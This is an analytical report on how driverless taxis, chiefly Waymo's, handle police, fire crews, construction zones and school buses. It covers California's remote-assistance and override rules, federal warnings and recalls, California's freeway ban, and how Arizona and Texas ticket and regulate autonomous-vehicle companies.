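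Both versions depend on somebody remembering to act. If a dispatcher forgets to extend the avoidance area, taxis may return while hoses are still across the road. Under the first draft, a dispatcher who forgot to clear the area would have kept taxis off an open street, which is the safer mistake. But the city's responders would have had to send each clearance, and a dispatcher can reduce the risk of taxis returning too soon by choosing a longer initial duration. The rules don't cover ending an avoidance area early.

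### Depending on remote staff and a signal

On February 3, 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published their answers that March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to say how often their cars need help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has enough staff to answer a police call during a busy hour.

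Waymo has disclosed that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 taxis, Axios reports, or roughly one for every 43 cars. This may be ample on an ordinary day, but in a power cut or an earthquake many cars would need help at once. If one taxi in 20 needed help, 70 people would have to handle 150 cars, and some of them would also be needed for calls from the police. The total does not show how many of the assistants belong to the Emergency Response Team.

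California sets no minimum ratio of staff to cars. Under section 227.40, a company only has to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs. The company itself certifies that it meets the 30-second standard. SFMTA asked the DMV to require monthly reports showing how many calls from responders connected within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The DMV's summary of the final reporting rules lists system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking, collisions and mileage, but not answering times. Police and fire departments could start timing their own calls, which would at least give the DMV something to compare with the certifications.

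Markey's office was most critical of Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote assistants. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff. Waymo requires these workers to hold a local driving licence, but Markey's office argues that this is no substitute for passing an American test. California requires remote assistants to have a valid licence but does not specify which country must issue it, so Waymo's practice seems to comply. The DMV also dropped a plan to issue each assistant a permit, reasoning that assistants often change jobs and do not drive. The overseas staff matter less to an officer at a traffic stop, because Waymo's emergency team is in the United States.

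The report also emphasises latency, the delay in communication between a car and its remote staff. Waymo gave average one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those overseas. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. A delay of 250 milliseconds hardly matters when a firefighter wants a stationary car moved.

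Losing the connection completely is much more serious. Several companies told Markey that their cars are often designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, if they cannot communicate with staff in time. This is a sensible precaution for a moving car, but it may leave a fire crew with a stopped car that nobody at the company can move. The car's voice device may not work either if it uses the same connection.

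The DMV requires a redundant communications network for monitoring each car and for passengers' link to staff. In June 2025 SFMTA pointed out that the draft did not require one for responders' link, and the DMV did not add that requirement to the adopted section. Companies may well run both links over the same equipment, which would give responders the backup too. A second network helps when one mobile carrier fails, but helps less in a disaster that disables or overloads several.

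Even with a good connection, the software may not do what the remote staff ask. Waymo told Senator Markey that its driving system can reject a remote assistant's suggestions, and the other companies gave similar assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey doubts this in his report, citing a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. The software might also refuse a suggestion that emergency crews need it to follow, such as mounting the kerb to let a fire engine through. Tesla is better placed to handle this because its remote staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 mph.

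When he asked federal regulators to investigate, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup for the software. That seems right, and removing the assistants would make a responder's job harder. But responders also need a backup for when they cannot reach an assistant.

### Whether every car should have an override

As a backup, some cars may have an override system, which lets someone at the car move it. Only for these cars, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override in an emergency, so that they can immobilise or move the car, and must train them to use it. Medical crews may send geofencing messages but have no such right to the override. The California DMV's press release lists access to manual overrides among the new requirements but doesn't mention that the duty applies only to cars that have one.

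The DMV had proposed to require an override in every car. It added the condition after companies and others objected, and its statement of reasons sets out their arguments. The best is that the statute covers only cars that already have an override, so a general requirement would go further than legislators had. Commenters also argued that vehicle equipment is a matter for the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Lawyers writing on Inside Global Tech raise the same doubt about the voice device and the cabin indicator. California still requires both, but a state statute supports the DMV on those requirements.

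Some companies build taxis with no manual driving controls, and adding a steering wheel and pedals would defeat much of the purpose of the design. A simple low-speed controller might be enough, because the statute describes an override only as a system that allows someone physically present to move the vehicle. The controller would still cost money and need careful testing.

The last objection was that companies must publish their interaction plans, and commenters feared that instructions for taking over a car would reach the wrong people. Passengers would be most at risk, because a stranger could stop the car or drive it away with them inside. But the adopted rules still require a company whose cars have an override to publish instructions for immobilising them with it, so the risk of misuse cannot justify the exemption for cars without one. That risk is a better reason to keep the means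 of access secret, perhaps with a key or code that only emergency services hold, although thousands of responders would then have to keep it safe.

The lack of an override can also harm passengers. If a taxi loses its connection on a railway crossing or beside a spreading fire, a responder who can move it immediately may save the people inside. The responder could help passengers out if they can walk, but the car would still block the way for everyone else.

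San Francisco, by contrast, worries that companies will leave responders to move stalled cars to save the cost of sending staff. SFMTA wrote that police and firefighters should not serve as "valets" at taxpayers' expense. It asked for a time limit on companies' field response, which would discourage this while leaving the override available to crews who need it. There is a strong case for requiring both the override and the time limit, since an override is most useful in the minutes before company staff can arrive. The DMV has required neither, so a crew that finds a car with no override and no signal must wait for the company's staff or a tow truck.

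## Waymo cars at emergency scenes and road closures, 2025–2026

When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo taxis stopped at intersections, as Paoletto mentions. None had a driver whom an officer could wave on. The cars had to come off the road because they could not handle the loss of working signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a survey of incidents involving driverless cars, describes people swerving around cars that had stopped abruptly in a power outage.

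Drivers in California must treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign and take turns. Taking turns is hard for software because people settle the order by nodding and waving to each other, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A car that waits until its path is clearly safe may wait a long time at a crowded junction, holding up the traffic behind it.

Cars with the same software can also fail together, in a way that human drivers would be unlikely to. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same moment in the travel lanes of North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not move, according to a court case that Tandon and colleagues cite.

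Gridlock stranded driverless cars again on July 4, 2026. An officer in a traffic jam needs to move a stationary car, rather than stop a moving one as at a traffic stop. The usual methods work badly there. Remote staff can give the car a new destination, but it can't get there if the street ahead is full, and a tow truck has to come through the same traffic.

California's rules on emergency lines and geofencing messages took effect on July 1, but they may not have helped much on July 4. Setting up geofencing can take 30 business days, so a department that first asked on July 1 could still have been waiting in August. Holiday traffic is also probably too predictable to count as a sudden emergency.

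A responder can sometimes drive the car away, if it has a steering wheel. Tandon and colleagues describe a driverless car that stopped in the road in Austin, Texas, in 2026, near a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it away by hand. The incident took responders away from the wounded, but a count of collisions would miss it because the car hit nothing.

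### The federal letter of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, Jonathan Morrison, head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). He said some cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

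Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes are not edge cases, the engineering term for rare and difficult situations. He called the failures a "functional insufficiency", which is a more serious charge than a glitch because safety engineers use the term when a system is working as built but was never good enough for the task.

He asked companies to focus their resources on the problem immediately, and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He did not ask for data or set a date for a repair. He did not name any companies or say how many incidents had occurred, so the pattern is hard for an outsider to assess.

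The letter is weakest on penalties. Morrison reminded the companies that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, but he mentioned no equivalent for a company. He wrote only that NHTSA would continue to use its enforcement authority against developers that did not address significant safety concerns. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* noted a week later that it was unclear how the agency would punish anyone. NHTSA often opens investigations into similar concerns, but it had not opened one into this issue. According to Axios, Morrison was clearly targeting Waymo, which declined to comment.

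A public warning has the advantage of reaching every developer on the same day, and the agency doesn't first have to prove a defect in one company's software. But NHTSA was also trying to help the industry. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that accompanied the letter, listed the agency's work on removing regulatory barriers. NHTSA had also begun to draft its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017 and to develop national performance standards for driverless cars.

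Those standards could eventually give the warning some force, although federal law requires them to be objective. A rule that cars must "respect police officers" would not be objective enough. NHTSA would need something closer to a driving test, with fixed scenarios, gestures and a pass mark. Tandon and colleagues describe a draft engineering standard, IEEE P3474, that proposes scenarios and measurements for judging whether a machine behaves as people expect. The draft covers situations such as unclear right of way, and a regulator could use the same method for hand signals.

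Any change in the cars is hard to trace to the letter. Waymo recalled its fleet over police hand signals that November, the kind of repair Morrison wanted, but the recall followed a collision.

### Construction zones and a repair that did not hold

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes began before the letter. The company described it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form companies file when they recall a vehicle or its equipment. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on April 19 the same thing happened five times. Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars responded to closures.

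On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into an active construction area. Elliot Slade, who was riding in one with his fiancée, told the television station KPIX that the car reached 70 mph in the construction lane, according to The Washington Times (2026). "No one was picking up," he said, and he could not jump into the driver's seat. California's 30-second standard, which took effect six weeks later, covers calls to the company from police and fire crews, so it would not have guaranteed Slade an answer.

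The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19. Waymo told NHTSA that the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway, or both. In the second case, a car might detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because its software ranked something else as the greater danger.

Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. It owned them all and could send them new software, so none had to go back to a workshop. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave higher priority to avoiding them, and slowed the cars when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, and by June 29 every car that could drive without a person had the update.

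*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's later recall documents list eight further closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9.

That makes 13 listed entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The totals are close, but the repair may still have helped, because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn and it mentions "other events" in its June filing without itemising them. Still, the 11 autumn incidents suggest that the repair did not fix the problem.

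### The freeway order of November 2026

Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on November 5, a DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The closure was near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco encountered California Highway Patrol officers running a traffic break, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

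In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was before moving to California, but stayed behind the first one because the police car's lights and swerving made it clear that drivers should not overtake.

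Maxwell describes a video, shared by ABC7 on November 10, in which the Waymo came up fast behind the patrol cars and tried to pass them, at one point using its turn signal. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. Potter says one officer cut across its path to slow it. The officers held the car back by using their own vehicles as a barrier, which is a risky way to give an instruction.

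They could also have sent a notice of noncompliance, marked for priority review. The highway patrol had not commented when Maxwell wrote about the video on November 11. It is not publicly known whether anyone issued a notice.

The DMV says its order took effect that same day, November 11. The public learned of it only on November 17, which is why some coverage makes it look a week more recent. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The traffic break "also contributed", in KQED's paraphrase. The finding therefore rests mainly on the danger to road workers and secondarily on the attempt to pass the police.

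Groveman also said that the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May 18 entries. This is the strongest part of the DMV's case, because Waymo had already found a cause and updated its fleet, yet its cars were again driving among construction crews. Nobody had been hurt, and a single entry into a closed lane might have warranted only a notice and some questions. After repeated entries, the DMV could hardly rely on another promised software fix while the cars kept running.

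The order lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter reports that the company must show its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable, Potter adds. Rivers reports that on November 30 Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and keeping its taxis off freeways in the meantime. There was no sign by early December that the DMV had lifted the order.

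Waymo stopped its freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The taxis still run on ordinary streets, and Waymo planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The California DMV has no authority outside the state, so Waymo could end the voluntary pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin without the DMV's agreement.

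On November 19 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the entire fleet.

The people and agencies that dealt with the freeway incidents acted at very different speeds.

| Who acted | What they did | When | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway patrol officers | Blocked the car with their own vehicles | At once | One car |
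| Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Restricted freeway driving | The day after the May 18 entries | Waymo's freeway operations |
| California DMV | Barred driverless operation on freeways | Six days after the November 5 entries | All freeways in California |
| Waymo, filing with NHTSA | Recalled the driving software | Two weeks after the November 5 entries | The fleet nationwide |

Waymo, which has the data and controls the software, was the quickest to act on more than one car. But it also decided when the cars could return. They returned in June and were entering closed lanes again by October. Under the DMV's order, Waymo can't decide alone when its cars return in California.

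### Why an officer's signal is hard for software

The recall over hand signals came after a collision. A Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions at a junction, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

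When a passing truck hides an officer who has raised a hand to stop traffic, a human driver remembers the signal and waits. An autonomous car needs a rule for how long to follow an instruction once the officer is out of sight. A car that drops the instruction too soon drives into traffic that the officer has just waved through, while one that keeps it too long stays at the junction after the officer has left. Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall concerned a similar error. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had stopped for a bus and then set off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

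Before the car can remember an instruction, it has to detect a person in the road and recognise that this person has authority over traffic. It must then determine whether a gesture is meant for it or for the car in the next lane, and which ordinary rule the gesture suspends. An officer may wave a car through a red light or send it down the wrong side of the road, so the software must promptly make manoeuvres it has learned never to make.

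Tandon and colleagues trace the difficulty to how engineers usually divide up the driving task. One part of the software detects objects, another predicts where they will move, a third plans a path that avoids them and obeys traffic law, and a fourth steers and brakes. None of these parts is obviously responsible for obeying people with authority to direct traffic. A system built strictly this way could detect an officer, predict that the officer will stay in the junction, and plan a careful route around them as it would for any pedestrian, ignoring the officer's order. They also note that unusual scenes are poorly represented in the data these systems learn from.

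The paper goes too far when it suggests that current cars cannot read hand signals at all. Waymo's car followed the officer until it lost sight of them, so its software already had some means of reading those signals. That ability seems to fail in conditions that will occur at any busy junction.

Drivers also have to follow signals from objects and vehicles. A line of flares closes a lane even without a sign. A patrol car on the shoulder usually means that drivers should slow down and pass with care, while one parked across the lane means that they should not pass. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were moving, which made their meaning even harder to interpret. If the software missed the meaning of the lights and the weaving, it may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, which drivers normally signal to overtake.

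Making the cars more obedient also carries a risk. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A thief or prankster could easily direct a car that obeys anyone in a bright vest. But requiring proof of identity would make the car useless at a crash, where the first person to direct traffic may be a passer-by. Human drivers judge from context whom to obey and sometimes get it wrong, so a car that occasionally obeyed the wrong person would not necessarily be worse.

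When the software can't resolve such a scene, it usually stops the car. The reasoning behind this "minimal risk condition" is that a slower car is less likely to hit anything, which makes sense if a sensor has failed on a quiet street. Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car, which an ambulance in a narrow street can't do. In 2024 several driverless cars in Austin pulled over because of severe weather, as designed, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A police officer had to deal with one of them.

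A car that stops for the police may move again. The paper includes a 2022 San Francisco case in which officers pulled over a driverless car for driving at night without headlights. The car stopped, moved forward when an officer walked away, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. An officer can't tell from this whether the car is leaving or moving to a better place to park.

The survey collects incidents from news reports, hearings and public records, so it cannot show how often they occur. Although its table is headed "AV stopping incidents", it also includes several cases of cars failing to stop. One car drove away from officers during a vehicle stop, and others drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires, according to a 2024 hearing. These cases need the opposite correction from the Austin ones, so a rule that made cars stop more readily would help at a closed road but do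 harm in front of a fire station.

Tandon and colleagues recommend teaching cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions, and giving people more ways to guide them remotely. Teaching cars to understand gestures and speech would help officers more, because responders often have only seconds to act and remote guidance adds a delay, as the researchers acknowledge. Axios expects companies to need either better technology or more emergency staff, but they will probably need both for some time, since staff must handle whatever the software gets wrong.

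### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Potter reports that Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said those on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also said it was working with the DMV and other officials to resume freeway service. In July, the trial lawyer Amy Witherite had criticised this kind of answer, telling Axios that Waymo calls every bad night an isolated incident and that at some point a pattern becomes "a track record". Lawyers who sue over crashes have an interest in saying so, but the 24 listed entries into closed lanes between April and November support her point.

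The company's better defence is its safety record. According to Waymo figures cited by Potter, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer serious ones, over the miles they drove without a human specialist on board. If these figures are even roughly right, the cars have prevented many injuries, and regulators would be wrong to ignore that.

Crash rates leave out most of the failures in this period because they did not cause a crash. Neither the car in front of the emergency vehicle in Austin nor the cars that drove into the freeway closures were in a collision. If a taxi blocks an ambulance and delays it by five minutes, the patient may die, but the taxi company's injury figures would not include that death.

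Emergency scenes also make up a tiny share of all driving, so poor performance there would barely change the published average. Suppose, as an invented example, that one mile in a thousand passes an emergency scene, and that Waymo's cars cause injuries on those miles at ten times the average human rate. If they had 83% fewer injury crashes than human drivers everywhere else, the overall reduction would still be 82%. Waymo's cars may be far safer than this around emergency crews.

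The average doesn't show that Waymo is worse than people at obeying officers, either. Human drivers also drive into construction zones and block fire engines, and some flee from the police, which Waymo's cars are not known to do. A fair comparison would need data on how often each kind of driver met a closure or an officer's signal, and how often they responded correctly. Waymo's logs should contain much of this data for its own cars. Nobody keeps such a log for human drivers, though police and road crews could record a sample at a few work zones.

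The crash record is more relevant to the harm the freeway order might do. Some passengers will switch to a car with a human driver, and if the 82% figure holds on freeways, those trips will be more dangerous. Others will take a slower Waymo trip on city streets. The DMV has to weigh these effects against the danger to road crews who rely on cones to keep traffic out. It chose a fairly narrow measure, allowing the taxis on city streets but barring them from freeways, where a mistake at 70 mph could kill a worker. That seems reasonable after one failed repair, but the case for the restriction will weaken if Waymo can show, with a person in the driver's seat, that its cars now stay out of closed lanes.

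## Traffic tickets addressed to the company in Arizona and Texas

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law in Arizona or Texas, the police can issue an ordinary ticket to a company. The company then owes a fine, which California's notice of noncompliance does not impose. Arizona and Texas both treat the software as the driver when judging the violation, but each names somebody else to receive the ticket.

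### Whom the statutes name

Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires a company to give the state a written statement before it runs cars without a human driver. The statement must acknowledge, among other things, that whoever submits it "may be issued a traffic citation or other applicable penalty" if the car breaks a traffic law. Police may therefore ticket the company even if it does not own the car and did not write its software.

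Texas law used to treat the owner of the driving system as the operator, as shown in LegalFix's *Section 545.453. Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle* (2019). In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced that rule and created a state authorisation for commercial driverless fleets. The ticket now goes to the authorisation holder, or to the car's owner if the car does not run under an authorisation.

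| | Arizona | Texas before the 2025 bill | Texas under the 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as the operator | The engaged driving system | The owner of the driving system | The engaged driving system |
| Who gets the ticket | Whoever submitted the written statement | The owner of the driving system, as operator | The authorisation holder, or otherwise the vehicle's owner |
| Operative words | "may be issued a traffic citation" | "is considered the operator" | "shall be issued any citation" |

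The word "shall" in the Texas rule determines who receives a ticket, but it probably does not oblige an officer to write one. The rule also covers only cars capable of Level 4 or 5 automation. In a Level 3 car, the engaged system is still the operator, but the bill does not specify who receives the ticket, so a driver and a manufacturer could blame each other, as they could in California.

The change may have left private owners worse off. A person who buys a Level 4 car gets the ticket under the new wording, whereas before they could argue that the company that made the driving system still owned that system.

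### The Phoenix stop of June 2024

On June 19, 2024, almost three years after Arizona's rule took effect, a Phoenix police officer pulled over an empty Waymo. According to The Independent's *Nobody's home*, the officer walked up to the driver's window, and the car connected him to a support representative. He told the representative that the car had driven into oncoming lanes near a construction area.

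Police1 reports that Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs and said something then blocked the car from returning to its lane for about 30 seconds. When the officer pulled in behind it, the car drove on to clear the intersection and stopped in the next available parking lot. The episode lasted about a minute. A human driver might have done the same, but the officer could not tell at first whether the car was looking for a safe place to stop or driving away.

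The officer did not issue a ticket. The reason listed in police dispatch records was "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER", which misstates Arizona law, since police can ticket the company. A Phoenix police spokesperson explained more carefully that a ticket to the company was "not feasible", according to techyes' *Phoenix waymo car pulled over traffic stop oncoming lane police*.

The obstacle was probably practical, because an officer's ticket form normally has spaces for a driver's licence number and signature, and a company has neither. Finding an address should have been easier, since Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes* shows that the state's police protocol for driverless cars covers how companies provide contact details "for insurance and citation purposes". It is unclear whether Phoenix police have since adopted a procedure for such tickets. Any department could easily do so by giving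 officers the company's legal name and address in advance and telling them what to write in the driver's boxes.

The car's mistake was more dangerous than the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, and the officer had a power that San Bruno's officers lacked. Both stops ended with a conversation with the company and no penalty.

### Cameras on Austin's school buses

In Austin, Texas, Waymo has regularly received tickets for violations recorded by cameras rather than written up by officers. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus moves or turns the signals off. The Austin Independent School District has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. When a camera records a car passing illegally, the registered owner receives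 a violation notice by post under a city ordinance, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

A Waymo's registered owner is Waymo LLC. Nobody has to stop the car or prove whether software or a person was driving. The system was already in use for human drivers before Waymo's cars were a problem, and it didn't have to be changed to cover Waymo's cars.

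The cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between August 19, the first day of school, and November 14, 2025, or about one and a half a week. In the same autumn, the district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to all drivers, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo accounted for roughly one in 350. Few of Austin's cars were Waymos, so that small share is not reassuring by itself, but a taxi also drives far more than a private car and would meet more buses. A fair comparison would count passes per encounter with a stopped bus, and neither the district nor Waymo has published that figure.

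Waymo traced some of the passes to a conflict between two rules in its software. It told NHTSA in its recall report that its cars try not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, and in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, a car that had properly stopped for a school bus might predict that the bus was about to move, determine that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the way while the stop arm was still out and children could still be crossing.

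Engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events, and on October 30 Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it between November 5 and November 17. With the new software, a car prioritises staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

On November 5, as the installation began, Waymo wrote to the school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on November 20 that five of the 19 passes had happened since that letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working as intended and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7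 p.m. until the company could guarantee they would obey the law.

The five passes were weaker evidence than the district thought, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 passes happened on November 14, three days before Waymo finished updating its cars. But the district had good reason to be angry, because Waymo had sent its reassuring letter too early.

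Waymo announced a recall on December 5 but refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company argued that its recent corrections were enough and that its cars now did better than human drivers around buses. The recall formally recorded a software repair that Waymo had finished in November on all 3,067 vehicles covered.

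### Passes after the repair

The cameras kept recording violations by Waymo cars. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* describes videos from December 11, 12 and 19, including one in which a Waymo slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed. Another pass on January 12, 2026 brought the district's count to 24, although some reports put it at 23.

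The January 12 pass had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose penalties. The empty Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction from the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

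Five human drivers passed the same bus, which casts some doubt on the claim that any human would have stopped, though it doesn't excuse the remote assistant. The case also shows an advantage of ticketing the company, because if the police had to ticket whoever made the mistake, they would need to investigate whether the software or the assistant was responsible. With a company ticket, Waymo pays in either case, and it is the only party that can correct both.

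Waymo's recall report suggests that the November repair could not have prevented every pass. The company linked only 12 citations to the faulty release, the first of them on September 25, so at least seven of the 19 Austin passes have no stated link to it. NewsNation reports that in some videos the cars did not stop at all, which is a different failure from stopping and setting off too soon.

The NTSB has since added a pass on March 25, 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin passes.

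NHTSA had opened an investigation into the problem on October 17, 2025, after a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened. On November 6, 2026, it replaced that investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a company's earlier recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

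NHTSA opened the query because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not concluded that the repair failed. The period after the repair was much longer than the period before it, and Waymo's fleet was growing, so each car was not necessarily passing buses more often.

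Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with Austin's tickets. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 19 passes before the repair was complete and five after, and the March 25 pass raises the later count to at least six. So NHTSA has probably counted many incidents that are not on the district's list. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the agency treats the totals as confidential, so the public cannot tell how many incidents there were or where they happened.

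Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If so, that is a large drop from one and a half a week, even allowing for the summer holidays. But a citation requires a camera or an officer, and NHTSA's count suggests that many passes led to no citation.

### Whether the fines changed anything

The Austin tickets cost $300 each. Waymo had paid about $7,200 for the 24 citations by January 2026, according to Particle.news. When the Field Safety Committee ordered the correction, the citations linked to that fault had cost at most $3,600, which must have been less than the salaries of the engineers who worked on the correction.

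The order of events also suggests that the fines did not prompt Waymo's October analysis. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Nobody issued a ticket for it, and the first related citation came three days later. NHTSA's investigation began after a video from Atlanta. Waymo's report does not disclose whether the rising number of tickets, the investigation or its own data prompted the analysis, but the fines were too small to have done so.

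The tickets have probably influenced Waymo more as evidence than as bills. Each came with a video, a date and a place, and the district could add them up without asking Waymo for anything. It used the total in its letter of November 20. Four days later Tanya Topka, an NHTSA official, cited the 19 incidents in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether the company had stopped operating at school times and whether it had a suitable software fix. On December 2, eight days after the email, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, which NHTSA is now re-examining.

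### What Texas can do to an authorisation

A state can also threaten a company's right to operate. The Texas bill requires any company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver to get authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Operating a commercial fleet without it is a misdemeanour, and each day counts as a separate offence. Privately owned cars in personal use do not need authorisation, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*.

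A company can get an authorisation with little difficulty. It gives its contact details and a description of its vehicles, and acknowledges in writing that they:

- can obey traffic law
- have a recording device
- comply with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails
- have a Texas title and registration
- have insurance

It must also certify that the state police have its plan for dealing with first responders. The department must approve any complete application, and the authorisation does not expire.

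The grounds for taking it away are narrow. The department has to determine that a vehicle "is not in safe operational condition" and that its operation endangers the public, which the bill defines as having caused, or being likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Traffic tickets alone are not enough, however many there are. This test could be awkward to apply to cases like the one involving Austin's school buses. A car that drives past a bus while a student is in the road could obviously kill someone, but a company could reply that its cars had made dozens of such passes without hitting anyone, so serious injury was possible but not likely.

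Suppose the department nevertheless sends a company a notice of intent on March 1, 2027, giving it 30 days to correct the problem. If the company does nothing, the department must issue its decision, say on April 1. The company has until April 11 to request a review, and the department then has up to ten days to answer. A suspension could take effect on April 21, more than seven weeks after the notice. If the company asks for a hearing, the state must hold it by June 20, or the company automatically gets its authorisation back. By contrast, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways six days after its cars drove into a closure.

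The company can also end the process before it loses anything by certifying within the 30 days that it has corrected the problem and explaining how. The bill does not require a test of the repair. Waymo's November 5, 2025 letter to the school district gave a similar assurance, and at least five more passes followed the completed repair. If the problem returned, the department could send a second notice, but the company would get another period to correct it.

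Texas can suspend an authorisation immediately only when a company fails to update its paperwork or supply a document the department has requested. Oddly, this means the state can take a fleet off the road faster for a missing form than for a pattern of dangerous driving. Legislators presumably wanted to protect companies from hasty decisions about safety, which is harder to judge than whether a document is missing. They could have done this by providing a quick hearing after an emergency suspension, as California does.

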